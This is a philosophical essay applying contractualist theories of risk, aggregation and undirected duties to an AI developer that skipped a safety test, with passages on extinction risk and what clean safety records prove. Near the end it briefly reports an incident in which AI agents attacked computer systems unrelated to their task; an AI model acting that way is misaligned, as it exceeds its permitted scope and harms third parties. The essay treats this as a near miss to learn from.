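Frick tests the two versions on a choice of vaccines, which Rüger sets out in full in *On Ex Ante Contractualism* (2018). A virus will kill a million children unless we vaccinate them. Vaccine 1 saves every child but leaves each with one permanently paralysed leg. Vaccine 2 gives each child, independently, a 99.9% chance of surviving unharmed and a 0.1% chance of dying. Vaccine 3 lets 999,000 children survive unharmed but does nothing for the other 1,000, whom doctors can already identify from their genes.

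In a choice between Vaccine 1 and Vaccine 3, both versions favour Vaccine 1, because certain death is a much heavier burden than a paralysed leg. They differ on the choice between Vaccine 1 and Vaccine 2. On the ex ante version, a 0.1% chance of death is a weaker complaint than certain paralysis, so we should use Vaccine 2. On the ex post version, we know that some child will almost certainly die if we choose Vaccine 2, and that child's complaint is stronger than any child's complaint about a paralysed leg, so we should use Vaccine 1. About 1,000 children would die under Vaccine 2, but the ex post reasoning would be the same if only one would.

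Frick's main argument for the ex ante version starts with one child, whom Rüger calls Ann. On Rüger's figures, full health is worth 10 to Ann, life with a paralysed leg 8, and death 0. Vaccine 1 gives her 8, while Vaccine 2 gives her an expected 9.99, so someone who cared only about Ann would choose Vaccine 2, and the same is true of every other child. If we use Vaccine 2, we can tell even the parents of a child who dies that we did what was best for that child, as far as anyone could know, which we couldn't tell any parent if we used Vaccine 1. James makes a related objection, quoted by Endörfer, that on the ex post version "complaints of death will always carry the day".

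This argument does little to help the developer who skipped the test. Vaccine 2 was a good bet for every child, but skipping the test was a good bet for the people exposed only if they got the model sooner or more cheaply as a result, by enough to outweigh the added danger.

Rüger finds the argument appealing but thinks it makes too much depend on ignorance. In his example, a villain has shut 26 hostages in glass boxes, one of ordinary glass and 25 of heavy glass. You must choose whether he shoots at the ordinary box, killing the person inside, or at the other 25, whose splinters will disfigure the hostages and reduce the value of their lives from 10 to 9.5. If you can see that Zeta is in the ordinary box, both versions require you to spare her. If the boxes are opaque and you can't tell who is in which, the expected value of each hostage's life is 9.62 if the villain shoots at the ordinary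 box and 9.52 if he shoots at the others. On the ex ante version, you should then let him kill whoever is in the ordinary box. Rüger cannot see why opaque glass should make any moral difference, and his objection seems right.

A developer could exploit this by not finding out who is vulnerable to its product, so that everyone has a tiny complaint instead of a few people having a very large one. Frick answers that we may act in ignorance only if we can justify not spending more to learn more. But that depends on whether the developer could justifiably refuse to spend $5 million on the test it skipped, which is what we are trying to determine.

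Steuwer, by contrast, discounts everyone's complaint only when it is still a matter of chance who will die. In one of his cases, a government can avert a catastrophe in two ways. The first would take the leg of a known man in Florida. The second would release a dust cloud over 40 million Californians and kill exactly one of them, who has a genetic predisposition that nobody has traced. Steuwer gives that person a full complaint against the dust, because he or she already exists and would be certain to die from it, whether or not anyone can identify them. So if a developer's model would give fatal advice to anyone taking some rare drug, those patients have a full complaint against its release, even if the developer can't identify them. If the model fails at random, nobody has more than a small complaint. A developer that never ran the test may not know which of these is true.

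### The skipped test in numbers

If 100 million people each face a one-in-ten-million chance of dying, the expected number of deaths is 100,000,000 ÷ 10,000,000 = 10. Two very different dangers can have this same expected number of deaths.

The risks may be independent, as they would be if the model occasionally gave one user lethal advice without affecting anyone else. The chance that all 100 million people survive is then (1 − 1/10,000,000) raised to the power of 100 million, which is about e⁻¹⁰, or 0.0000454, so the chance of at least one death is about 99.995%. Alternatively, the risks may all come from one shared event, such as an epidemic that someone starts with the model's help and that kills either everyone or no one. The chance that all 100 million people die is then one in ten million.

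| | Independent risks | One shared event |
|---|---|---|
| Each person's chance of death | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 10 million |
| Expected deaths | 10 | 10 |
| Chance that at least one person dies | 99.995% | 0.00001% |
| Strongest ex ante complaint | a 1-in-10-million chance of death | a 1-in-10-million chance of death |
| Strongest ex post complaint | almost certain death | a 1-in-10-million chance of death |

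If the risks were independent, the developer had about one chance in 22,000 of hurting nobody. An auditor who learned that nobody had died would have good reason to suspect that the estimate was too high or that the risks were shared rather than independent. But the auditor would be judging in hindsight, so this doesn't excuse the developer.

The last row of the table is a problem for the ex post version. Steuwer shows this with two further ways of averting his catastrophe. In Guns, a separate randomised weapon points at each of the 40 million Californians, and each weapon has a one-in-40-million chance of firing. In Gas, a cloud of gas has a one-in-40-million chance of turning toxic and killing them all. Both options carry the same risk for each person and the same expected loss of one life. But in Guns there is a 63% chance that at least one person dies, so the ex post version gives whoever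 fares worst a strong complaint. In Gas, even the person who fares worst is almost certain to live, so they have almost no complaint.

The legal philosopher Victor Tadros thinks we have a special reason to avoid situations where harm is sure to occur. Steuwer replies that a death is just as bad for the person who dies whether or not others die too, so it is hard to see why a second death should count for less than a first. If ex post contractualists agree, they have to add up the 40 million small complaints in Gas and then explain why we can't add up the football viewers' annoyance.

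Endörfer's rule for when a harm is foreseeable has the same problem. He states it in two ways, that each of *n* people faces a roughly 1 in *n* chance of harm, and that the chance of at least one person being harmed is near one. With independent risks, the release easily meets both conditions. With one shared event, each person's chance of harm is ten times what the first condition requires, but the second isn't met because almost certainly nobody will be harmed. Under the ex post version, developers would be judged less harshly for risking one enormous catastrophe than for risking scattered accidents with the same expected toll, a judgment few people would want to make.

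### One dollar each, or $100 million together

The ex ante version treats both forms of the skipped test the same way, but a different difficulty arises when we compare the complaints with the cost of the test. Economists price small reductions in risk using the "value of a statistical life", the amount worth spending to save one life on average. In the illustration below, which none of these philosophers uses, we assume that this value is $10 million and that the test would have removed the whole danger.

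Removing each person's one-in-ten-million chance of death is then worth $1. For 100 million people, that comes to $100 million, twenty times the price of the test. The test would have been worth running even if it had removed only a twentieth of the danger. But if we weigh complaints one at a time, the developer's $5 million burden outweighs each person's $1 objection. That would still be true if the developer exposed all 8 billion people alive to the same chance of death, with 800 expected deaths.

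Suppose instead that the developer passes the cost on to 100 million customers, who pay 5 cents each. Anyone's objection to the risk is now much stronger than anyone's objection to the price, so the developer should run the test. If a million shareholders bear the cost, each loses $5 and the test is again unjustified, but if ten million bear it, each loses 50 cents and the developer should run the test. The verdict changes at five million payers, although the danger and the total cost of removing it stay the same.

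Contractualists have met this difficulty in cases with fewer people. Sophia Reibetanz described 100 labourers working in a field near an unexploded mine. Fried works through the arithmetic in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?*. Only a bystander can disarm the mine, and he is certain to get pneumonia if he does. If he doesn't, one labourer will suffer an injury ten times as bad as the pneumonia. No one knows which labourer it will be, so the ex ante version counts each labourer's complaint as a hundredth of the injury, or a tenth of the bystander's pneumonia. It therefore permits the bystander to walk away, which even contractualists find unacceptable.

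Contractualists compare what happens in people's lives, so a company's $5 million may not count as a burden in the relevant sense. If a large developer spent that much on a test, probably nobody's life would go noticeably worse, and anyone judging such a company should ask who would actually have gone without. But the problem remains for a founder who would have had to sell her home to pay for the test. Her objection to running it would be stronger than the objection any one person she exposed would have to her skipping it, however many people she exposed.

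The version with 5 cents each also suggests how numbers can matter without anyone adding up complaints. One test protects every user, so the cost per user falls as the number of users rises. If the model had a single user, removing a risk worth $1 to her would cost $5 million, and she could hardly demand that. With 100 million users, each has a complaint no stronger than hers, but can say that people in her position could have been safe for 5 cents each.

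### Whether contractualists end up adding

Fried, a legal scholar at Stanford, would say that this still adds up gains and losses across people. Five cents against a dollar is the same comparison as $5 million against $100 million, with both figures divided by 100 million. She argues that we should expect this match when people don't know how things will turn out for them and risks and benefits fall fairly evenly, because the principles that offer each person the best prospects will then be roughly those that are best in total. The ex ante version thus brings back the adding across people that contractualists set out to avoid.

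In her view, the ex post version avoids those sums only by ruling out almost everything. Nearly any activity will kill someone if enough people do it often enough, and whoever is going to die can reject the principle that permits it. The economist and philosopher John Broome called this "moral gridlock". To escape it, many contractualists count a harm in full if they know it will happen and discount it if they don't. Fried thinks this makes the answer depend on when one asks and how one describes the risk. Suppose that a flu vaccine kills one person in a million and that ten million people will receive it. A one-in-a-million chance of death for each person and ten expected deaths are descriptions of the same injections, so it makes no sense to permit them under one description and forbid them under the other.

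If a product with 100 million users poses a one-in-ten-million chance of death to each of them, its developer can truthfully report that chance, and a critic can truthfully say that the product is expected to kill ten people. If Fried is right, neither should gain an advantage from how they describe the risk.

Frick could accept part of this. Fried says that contractualists might reach roughly the same results as people who add up gains and losses, but for different reasons, and those reasons matter when asking whether a person has been wronged. Choosing Vaccine 2 trades one prospect against another within each child's life, without sacrificing any child to the rest. That defence works only if the people at risk are also the ones who benefit. Fried agrees that the ex ante version of contractualism is a real alternative to adding up gains and losses when some people can tell in advance that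 they will do worse than others, but she thinks such cases are uncommon. She also suspects that contractualists would drop the restriction if keeping it meant giving up too much.

Releases of AI models may well be among the exceptions. The owners and the most enthusiastic users get most of the benefit, while people who have never used the model may share the risk. Kumar's example of air travel is similar, since an Amish farmer who never flies can still lose an arm to debris from a passing plane. Kumar would permit flying on two conditions, that airlines take due care and that anyone they injure has a claim to compensation. Endörfer doubts that ex ante contractualists can justify the second condition. If the farmer can complain only about having faced a one-in-a-million chance of injury, a millionth of the usual compensation should be enough, which Endörfer calls callous. By the same reasoning,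 the developer could have settled with everyone it exposed for a dollar each, and the family of a user who died would have received nothing more.

In a case of pure risk, no one is hurt and there is nothing to compensate, so only Kumar's condition of due care applies. Skipping a cheap and useful test seems plainly to breach that condition. According to Rowe, Kumar holds that one person wrongs another by not treating her as someone to whom he owes a justification. A developer could then wrong the people it exposed to a risk simply by never considering them, much as on Wallace's account, even if it could have justified the risk.

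Frick responds to cases with overwhelming numbers by denying that individual complaints are the whole of morality. Francis challenges him with a lottery that will kill 800 of eight million New Yorkers, chosen at random, unless we stop it by letting a Californian named Ted die. Each New Yorker has a one-in-ten-thousand chance of death, while Ted would be certain to die if we stopped the lottery, so the ex ante version implies that we should save Ted. Frick accepts that we should save the 800 instead, but says our reason is the good it does them, not any complaint of theirs. Francis thinks this makes complaints redundant, since it is unclear what they contribute if reasons of wellbeing can determine when to add up benefits across people and when not to.

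Francis would keep the complaints but change the rule for counting them. Many philosophers accept partial aggregation, on which enough fairly serious harms, such as lost limbs, can outweigh a graver one, such as a death, but no number of trivial harms, such as headaches, can. Francis argues that a small risk of death belongs with the serious harms. The low probability weakens each person's claim but doesn't entitle us to ignore it. If we must choose between saving 100 Texans who are otherwise certain to die and protecting eight million New Yorkers from a one-in-ten-thousand chance that they all die, we should protect the New Yorkers, because that saves 800 lives on average. This view gives the right answer to both forms of the skipped test, since everyone's claim counts and the claims together are worth twenty times the cost.

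Steuwer considers a similar proposal and rejects it. Suppose we can save only one of two dying people, and saving one of them would mean calling an ambulance, which has a tiny chance of running somebody over. If tiny risks of death always count, we must save the other person for that reason alone, which seems an unfair way to decide who lives. The objection has some force in rescue cases, but it barely applies to the developer, whose competing interest was $5 million rather than another life.

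Others have looked for a middle position. Suikkanen, in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, would count both the harms people suffer and the risks they live under. Rüger thinks contractualists should return to an amended ex post version. Scanlon himself moved towards Frick's position after reading a draft of Frick's article. *Individualist Theories and Interpersonal Aggregation* (Zhang 2024) quotes Scanlon's remark about finishing the book: "I was under no illusion that I had solved the problem of aggregation".

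All these writers can say that the developer should have run the test, but they would give different reasons. If Francis is right, the reasons for the test are the claims of the people exposed, so by skipping it the developer disregarded a claim that each of them could make. On Frick's view, the decisive reason may have been the general good of saving ten lives, in which case the developer did wrong without necessarily wronging any of the 100 million. Francis's theory is simpler and handles the numbers better, but partial aggregation doesn't by itself show that a person has been wronged individually when their claim prevails only when combined with those of millions of others.

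### Extinction risk and the Faust parameter

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström applies this kind of arithmetic to the whole world. *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (Häggström, 2025), written just before OpenAI released its model GPT-5, opens with a taxi driver approaching a lifting drawbridge. The driver asks his passengers whether he should try to jump the gap, which would save five minutes at a 1% risk of killing everyone in the car. Häggström thinks OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, faced a similar choice with incomparably more at stake, and notes that the driver, unlike Altman, asked the people he would be putting at risk.

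If a model has a one-in-a-million chance of killing all 8 billion people alive, the expected number of deaths is 8,000. Häggström gives this figure great weight but doesn't treat it as conclusive, because multiplying a tiny probability by an immense loss leads to well-known puzzles in decision theory, such as Pascal's wager. For a contractualist, these deaths would be a shared event like Steuwer's gas, and each person's chance of death is only ten times what it was in the skipped test.

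The odds people in the field discuss are often much higher than that. In 2023 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed the term "Faust parameter" for the highest probability of human extinction that a person would accept for the sake of continued AI development, and put his own at 2%. He argued that humanity faces other mortal dangers anyway and that AI might save us from them. Häggström says only that his own figure is far below the current risk, which he puts in double-digit percentages. He thinks developers must show that the risk is small before they deploy a model, and that they have failed to do so.

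At 2%, it hardly matters whether risks to different people can be added up. Each person's own chance of death is 200,000 times what it was in the skipped test, and she can object to that whatever the risk to others. Aaronson's defence has the same form as Frick's argument for Vaccine 2, since he claims that the gamble is a good one for the people who run the risk. Whether it is depends on how likely we are to die without advanced AI, and people disagree enormously about that.

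Häggström warns against applying such a limit to each new model separately. If every release carries a 2% chance of extinction, and the chances are independent, the probability that humanity survives *n* releases is 0.98ⁿ. This falls from 50.3% after 34 releases to 49.3% after 35, at which point extinction is more likely than survival. To keep the total risk at 2% over 35 releases, each could carry a risk of no more than about 0.06%. Real risks would not stay constant. A run of harmless releases might show that the danger was smaller than people feared, while more capable models might be more dangerous. But with several companies each releasing several models, 35 releases is not many, and a developer that examines only its own next release will not notice the total risk.

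### Who could consent

Aaronson treats the Faust parameter as a matter of individual judgement, but when the danger falls on everyone, it is unclear whose judgement should count. A patient can refuse an operation, and it seems natural to ask for the same right against a developer. Häggström reports the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson's objection that if everyone affected by a large engineering project had a veto, hardly any project that affects many people could go ahead. But Hansson also says that an arrangement without a veto should not be called informed consent, because it "leaves individuals without the right to opt out".

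Häggström concludes that the medical model fits badly here, but he still thinks companies need the public's collective democratic consent. He expects advanced AI to disrupt every part of the labour market and transform society even if it kills nobody, and he thinks it unjust to do that to people without such consent. Obtaining it would take elections in which the risks of AI were a central issue and voters were well informed about them. He wrote that neither condition was met as of August 2025.

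The proposal has limits that he doesn't explore. Voters in one country can't consent for people in another, and the model would endanger both. A vote may also have to be repeated. Fried discusses a pair of cases by the philosopher Frances Kamm, in which a town allows its ambulances to speed because this saves five patients for every pedestrian killed. Kamm approves because the policy improves everyone's chances at the outset. But she thinks the town may not commit its drivers in advance to keep going when a pedestrian is in front of them, because by then the risk is no longer in that person's interest. Fried thinks it arbitrary to let people out of the bargain at that point. If Kamm is right, though, a public that had accepted a small risk for everyone could withdraw its consent if it learned that the danger fell mainly on some known group.

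Outvoted people are the hardest to account for if the developer owes the test to each person separately. When a majority of 99 million votes to waive the test, they can give up only their own claims, and the other million keep theirs. The vote makes better sense if the developer owes the test to the public as a body, and to no one in particular, so that the public can waive it.

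## Duties to the public that are owed to no one in particular

If voters can waive a duty, the developer still owes it to the public. Some philosophers believe people also have serious duties that they owe to no one. Their best-known argument concerns nuclear waste.

### The Risky Policy

Derek Parfit's *Energy Policy and the Further Future* describes a case he called the Risky Policy. In a later version, quoted in Kumar's *Risking Future Generations* (2018), a community must choose between two energy policies, both completely safe for at least three centuries. The community chooses the one that would make people somewhat richer over the next hundred years, which involves burying nuclear waste where there is no risk of earthquakes for the next few centuries. Many centuries later, an earthquake releases radiation that gives thousands of people an incurable disease, which kills them at about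 age 40. The disease strikes only people born after the release, and their lives, though short, are worth living.

Most people first think that the community wronged those who died. Parfit compares the policy with the conduct of a technician who is too lazy to check a tank of nuclear waste. Two centuries later the tank leaks, killing and injuring thousands. The technician cannot defend himself by saying that his victims did not exist when he skipped the check, because they would have been born whatever he did and would have escaped harm if he had checked the tank.

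The victims of the Risky Policy cannot say that they would have been better off without it. Parfit (1984) claims in *The Non-Identity Problem* that anyone not conceived within a month of when they were in fact conceived would never have existed, because each of us grew from a particular egg and sperm. A policy that changes how people live also changes whom they marry and when they have children. Even the British miners' strike of 1974, which ended television broadcasts an hour early, affected the timing of thousands of conceptions. Such effects spread with each generation, until nobody alive would have been born under the other policy.

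If the community had chosen the safe policy, the people who died at 40 would never have lived. A life worth living is not worse for someone than no life, so the Risky Policy was not worse for them or for anyone else who ever lived. If an act can be wrong only when it is worse for somebody, the community did nothing wrong. This is the non-identity problem, and the example of Alma and her depleted resources has the same structure.

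Parfit denies that wrongs require victims, and is inclined to think the objection to the Risky Policy is just as strong as the objection to the technician's laziness. He supports this by comparing two medical programmes. One would test pregnant women for a condition that disables the child they are carrying, and treat it. The other would test women before they conceive for a condition that causes the same disability but soon goes away, and advise those who have it to wait two months before conceiving. Each programme would lead to 1,000 more children a year being born without the disability, but there is money for only one. Cancelling the pregnancy tests would be worse for particular children, whom doctors could have cured, while cancelling the tests before conception would be worse for no one, because the women who waited would have had different children. Parfit judges the two programmes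 equally worthwhile, and many people agree with him.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem*, the philosopher David Boonin accepts that choices which bring badly off people into existence are not wrong as long as those people's lives are worth living. He suggests that we condemn these choices because we confuse them with ordinary cases, in which people who are badly off have usually been made worse off. But people who have clearly understood the difference for decades still condemn these choices, so confusion is probably not the explanation.

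### Whether impersonal duties are too weak

One natural conclusion is that the community had a serious duty not to choose the Risky Policy but did not owe it to anyone. Kumar grants that this view seems to lose nothing of moral importance, since we would still have weighty duties to protect future generations. But he thinks it is mistaken because of what happens when such duties conflict with the claims of living people.

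His example is the argument that governments cannot do much about climate change because people would lose their jobs. We usually think that what we owe to particular people takes priority over our other reasons. So if we owe duties to the living but have only impersonal duties about the future, there is a respectable argument for putting the living first, even if their interests do not come first merely because they are alive.

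This may underestimate impersonal duties. Jonker's *Directed Duties and Moral Repair* (2020) describes someone who promises to help Stephanie move house and then learns that an old friend is in town the same day. If they take the promise seriously, they exclude the pleasure of seeing the friend from consideration rather than just finding that the promise outweighs it. Jonker thinks undirected duties have the same force. The duty not to cut down a redwood for fun rests on the tree's value and need not be owed to anyone, but it also rules out certain reasons for acting.

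If that is right, a developer with an undirected duty to run a safety test cannot treat the $5 million it would save by skipping the test as something to weigh against the danger. Kumar's worry still applies when an undirected duty conflicts with something the developer owes to a particular person. Suppose the developer had promised a hospital the model by a certain date, and patients there depended on getting it. The hospital would then have a claim against the developer, but the people protected by the test would not. In the case of the skipped test as described, however, the only known competing interest was money.

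### Kumar's standpoints

Kumar tries to show that the Risky Policy wrongs future people after all. He starts with a parent who is teaching a young child to ride a bicycle when a driver races past. The driver hits no one, but Kumar thinks she has wronged both parent and child. He thinks the Risky Policy would likewise wrong people in the distant future even if the waste never leaked.

To explain how it could wrong people whose existence depends on it, Kumar asks what it means to put someone at risk. A man who wants to know his risk of going bald before 50 needs a reference class, such as men of his age and background, and the proportion of them who go bald. His risk is the risk of a person of that description. Kumar also imagines a couple whose doctors tell them to take a drug for six months before conceiving, to avoid a risk of severe birth defects. They ignore the advice and have a healthy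 child. Even if it turns out that this child never carried the dangerous mutation, Kumar says that the parents put their child at risk and were lucky. The risk depends on the evidence they had about "their child", whoever that would be.

Contractualism, as Kumar understands it, also uses descriptions of this kind. Nobody can find out the tastes and circumstances of everyone their conduct might affect, so principles have to be justifiable to what he calls standpoints. A standpoint is a position that many people could occupy, together with the reasons that anyone in it would typically have. People who will live near the buried waste have reason to want not to die at 40, whoever they turn out to be. When a particular person occupies that standpoint, she acquires the entitlement that goes with it, and the community has wronged her in particular.

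Parfit would suspect a verbal trick here. In his analogy, a general can always make his side the winning side either by winning battles or by changing sides whenever he is about to lose. A community that protects "the people of the future" by choosing the safe policy resembles the general who changes sides, since it replaces the people who would have suffered with other people. Kumar replies that he claims only that whoever occupies the standpoint was entitled to more care, and that he is not comparing how well off anybody would have been.

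Another objection concerns consent. Parfit recalls a man, born to a 14-year-old mother, who wrote angrily to *The Times* after a politician welcomed a fall in teenage pregnancies. His early years had been hard, but he was glad to be alive. If told that his mother had violated his right to a good start in life, he could have waived that right. The victims of the Risky Policy might do the same. For Kumar, their gladness to be alive shows only how the decision to adopt the policy looks from within their own lives. Whether the community was entitled to make that decision depends on how it treated future people under the description available at the time.

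The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an example from the philosopher James Woodward that seems to support Kumar. A ticket agent refuses to sell Smith a seat because of his race, and the plane crashes, killing everyone on board. The refusal saves Smith's life, but the agent has still wronged him. However, the agent could not have known about the crash, whereas a community that understands the non-identity problem knows in advance that its victims will exist only because of its choice. Kumar's case for the distant future therefore remains open to doubt.

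He also concedes in a footnote that if nobody ever lived in that distant future, choosing the Risky Policy would still have been wrong, but it would have wronged no one. So he accepts that some wrongs may have no victim, even though he wants to trace these duties back to persons.

### A public whose members nobody can name

The skipped test is much more like the technician's unchecked tank than the Risky Policy. The 100 million people it exposed already existed, and any of them who died would have been worse off than if the developer had run the test. (A model with that many users might well affect who meets whom, and therefore who is born, so the non-identity problem would return for harms that appeared only in a century or two.) The developer could not name the people who might die, but Parfit explains why this is no excuse. Someone who shoots an arrow into a distant wood and wounds a stranger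 is grossly negligent if he should have known that people might be there, even though he had no idea who they were.

Kumar's account therefore covers the present public more easily than the future people for whom he designed it. Everyone the release exposed occupied the relevant standpoint, and establishing this doesn't require settling difficult questions about existence. Being unable to name a victim is not enough to show that the developer wronged no one.

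But the account does not show that each person's complaint is strong enough. Kumar takes the ex ante view, so a member of the public can complain only of a one-in-ten-million chance of death. On his view, the release wronged her only if that risk was impermissibly high, and contractualists already disagree about whether it was.

The choice of reference class can change the answer. Suppose that all ten expected deaths would fall among 10,000 people with a particular illness. Each person's risk is one in ten million if averaged over the whole public, but one in a thousand if averaged over people with the illness. Kumar says the description of the risk must use facts people can know and be defensible for the purpose at hand. An auditor could apply this by asking which groups the developer had reason to look at separately. A developer that had been warned about the illness could not defend itself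 by citing the average for the whole public, but one that had no reason to suspect that the illness raised the risk might be able to.

### Three accounts of the breach

There are three plausible accounts of what was wrong with skipping the test. They differ over who could have released the developer from its duty, who has grounds for complaint, and what would put things right.

| What the developer did | Who could waive the duty | Who may complain | What repair would be |
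|---|---|---|---|
| Wronged everyone exposed a little | Each person, but only for herself | Each person, in her own name | An apology addressed to those exposed, and the missing test |
| Wronged the public as a body | An institution that represents the public | That institution, on the public's behalf | An admission to the institution, and changes that it accepts |
| Wronged no one but breached an undirected duty | Nobody, unless a rule gives some official the power | Anyone, but nobody as a victim | Running the test and restoring the missing protection |

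Whichever account is correct, outsiders may criticise the developer. Jonker argues against Darwall that people who are owed a duty have no special standing to demand or to blame. If he stayed drinking coffee with you when he had promised to help Stephanie, you would have as much standing as she would to tell him to go. After he breaks the promise, though, he must apologise and make amends to Stephanie in particular, and only she can forgive him without waiting for anyone else to do so.

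This creates a difficulty for the view that the developer wronged everyone a little. Jonker doubts that people must apologise for trivial or remote harms, because making amends would then leave little room for anything else. He has in mind harms to bystanders, such as a friend who misses her favourite programme because she has to help Stephanie instead. But if a one-in-ten-million risk is also too slight to call for an apology, his theory implies that the developer did not owe the test to each person exposed. Defenders of the view need to say that the apology is for the developer's disregard, which was not small even though the risk was. That is plausible if the managers knew the odds and never considered the people affected, but less so if an engineer made an honest mistake in a calculation.

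The idea that the public can be wronged as a body fits the arithmetic better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Group Rights* describes the philosopher Joseph Raz's theory that a group has a collective right to a public good when its members' interests together justify imposing a duty on someone and no single member's interest would be enough. In the entry's example, a city has dangerous traffic, and the safety of all the pedestrians might oblige the authorities to build a network of walkways, although one pedestrian's safety would not. The skipped test has the same structure if we price the risk as before. 100 million people could together demand that the developer spend $5 million to remove a danger worth $1 to each of them, even though none of them could demand it alone.

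On this theory the members hold the right jointly, so the public does not need a mind or interests of its own. The theory can therefore cover the people exposed to an AI model, who are more like a crowd at a bus stop than a university or a company because they have no rules, officers or way of making decisions. But some philosophers think that a group can hold rights only if it has such procedures, and others think that only individuals can hold rights. Each person can also have a separate right to a public good. Someone who badly pollutes a town's air arguably violates every resident's own right to breathe clean air, and a defender of individual complaints could argue that a dangerous model likewise violates the rights of each person exposed to it.

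Institutions can supply some of what a crowd lacks. Jonker notes that a person who has wronged a tribe or a corporation may have to apologise to someone who holds office in it. Whatever the officer's own feelings, they should ask whether the group has received proper acknowledgement and can expect better treatment. A regulator or parliamentary committee could take this role for the developer. But users in Kenya have no representative in the United States Congress, so a company with customers worldwide might have to deal with many institutions and would still miss people whose governments took no interest. An apology to an institution also would not settle any separate complaints from individuals. Jonker remarks that if you wrong a small child and apologise to his mother, you cannot tell him when he grows up that you have already dealt with the matter.

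Someone's power to waive a duty does not show that the duty is owed to them. In another of Jonker's examples, the police may not search a home without a judge's consent. If they owe this duty to anyone, they owe it to the resident, although only the judge can release them from it. Similarly, a law could let a regulator exempt some models from testing, whether developers owed the testing to each user, to the public or to nobody.

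If the duty was owed to no one in particular, the developer has no victim to apologise to, but it can still put something right. Someone who felled a redwood, for example, might restore similar value elsewhere. The developer could run the test now, withdraw the model until it passes, and change whatever allowed managers to cancel the test. A public admission might also be useful, though there would be no victim to accept it or forgive the developer.

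More than one of these accounts may be true. Jonker thinks that whoever fells the redwood may breach both an undirected duty that rests on the tree's value and a duty owed to the people who enjoyed it. Even if he apologised to those people, he would still have some reason to feel guilty. Similarly, the developer might have wronged a few people at high risk, whom it had reason to consider separately, and also breached a wider duty concerning everyone else.

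### Whether the duty is only to produce good outcomes

Someone may object that an undirected duty to the public is just a duty to promote good outcomes. Parfit's explanation can be read this way. He objects to the Risky Policy because the people it brings into existence are worse off than the different people who would otherwise have existed, which is a claim about how good outcomes are. If the developer's duty rests only on how good outcomes are, a large enough benefit from releasing the model early would always cancel it, and a careless release that happened to do good might not breach it.

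A duty of care can bind someone even when breaching it happens to do good. In an example from Parfit, I drive drunk and crash into you, and you lose a leg. A year later war breaks out, and you would otherwise have been conscripted and killed. My drunken driving saved your life, but I am still to blame, because I knew that it might injure others and could not have known that it would save you. Parfit adds that a community that understands the non-identity problem differs from the driver, because it is not merely lucky that its choice is worse for nobody. The developer is like the driver, because on the day of release it could not have known that everyone would survive.

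This answers only the crudest form of the objection. Those who judge acts by their outcomes can use expected outcomes instead of actual ones, and both drunken driving and skipping the test had worse expected outcomes than the alternatives. To separate care from good outcomes, we need a case in which carelessness has the better expected outcome. Suppose the managers know that the test would prevent ten deaths on average, and that the same $5 million would prevent twenty if they gave it to a hospital. If only expected outcomes mattered, they should skip the test and make the donation. It seems clear that they should not, because they are the ones creating the danger, and saving other people does not entitle them to leave it unchecked.

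A defender of individual complaints will say that this verdict comes from the claims of the people exposed, and the example cannot rule that out. The redwood is better evidence that an undirected duty can be more than a duty to promote good outcomes. Jonker treats restoring similar value elsewhere as a way of repairing the damage. If that is right, a man who fells the tree for fun and then makes up the loss still has something to repair, even though the world contains as much value as before.

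### What depends on the answer

In practice, whether the developer owes the test to anyone mainly affects what it may weigh against the test. In *The Significance of a Duty's Direction*, Hedahl (2013) argues that when one person owes something to another, how much it matters to the second person counts in its own right, and she can decide, within limits, how much it matters. If the developer owed the test to its users, it would have to give weight to a user who said that her safety mattered more to her than having the model a month sooner. If it owed the test to the public as a body, a legislature could set the priority. If the duty is owed to no one, nobody can decide its importance in this way, so the developer and its critics have to argue about the test on its merits. Saving money would still be a poor excuse for not doing the test, but an urgent claim by a particular person might more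 easily outweigh it.

Whether the developer wronged anyone also affects who can seek compensation. Hedahl lists three powers that the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart thought belonged to anyone with a claim: to waive the duty, to enforce it after a breach, and to waive the compensation that follows. People with no claim have no compensation to waive. If the developer breached an undirected duty, a government might still fine it and spend the money on safety research, but people who were merely exposed to the risk could not ask for a share. If the developer wronged each of those people, they could at least ask, though they have no injury to be compensated for. If someone had died, the victim's family would have had a much stronger case, without needing to argue that the developer had wronged everyone else.

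Skipping the test was wrong if any of the three accounts is correct. All three rely on the same evidence: how large the danger was, how much the test would have reduced it, what the test cost, and what the developer knew or should have known. Someone could deny that it was wrong only by believing both that every wrong act must wrong somebody and that a one-in-ten-million risk gives nobody a claim, whether alone or together with others. That person would have to say that the developer did nothing wrong by accepting ten expected deaths to save $5 million. That conclusion is very hard to believe, which is a better reason to accept undirected duties to the public than anything in the story of the buried waste.

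## How to judge a developer's process when nothing went wrong

A record of releasing many models and never hurting anyone shows little about what a developer knew on the day of release or what it could easily have done. Developers under criticism can often cite such a record, including the developer that skipped the test.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose a careful developer runs a 1 in 10,000 chance of disaster with each release, a careless one runs a 1 in 100 chance, and the chances are independent. The careful developer has a 99.9% chance (0.9999¹⁰) of getting through ten releases without a disaster, and the careless one has a 90.4% chance (0.99¹⁰). The careless developer is a hundred times as dangerous, but the careful one is only about 1.1 times as likely to have a clean record. Someone who was initially 50% confident that they were looking at the careful developer should be 52.5%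 confident after ten releases without a disaster.

It would take about 230 clean releases for the evidence to favour a careful developer over a careless one by ten to one. But a disaster on any single release is a hundred times as likely if the developer is careless. People therefore learn far more about a developer's habits from an accident than from the accident-free years before it.

Real records are even weaker evidence, because successive models differ and tend to grow more capable. Häggström, writing in August 2025, grants that developers' safety tests seem to have worked, since no model had yet caused a society-wide disaster. But he thinks this is mostly because the models were still too weak to challenge the tests. Extinction adds a further problem, because anyone alive to inspect the record will find no extinction in it, however careless the developers were.

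Near misses are more informative because they happen more often. If the careless developer has a near miss in 50% of its releases and the careful developer in 5%, the careful developer is about 600 times as likely to go ten releases without one. This holds only if both developers look for near misses and report them, since a developer that monitors nothing will also report none.

Near misses at one company are also evidence for other companies. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, discusses an incident in which OpenAI's AI agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task. Amodei argues that all leading AI companies should act as if the incident had happened to them, though he says it is easy to dismiss because no one was harmed.

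### Five ways for a process to fail

A process failure is a defect in how a developer assessed a risk, decided what to do about it or guarded against it. The five main kinds appear below in roughly the order a developer can commit them.

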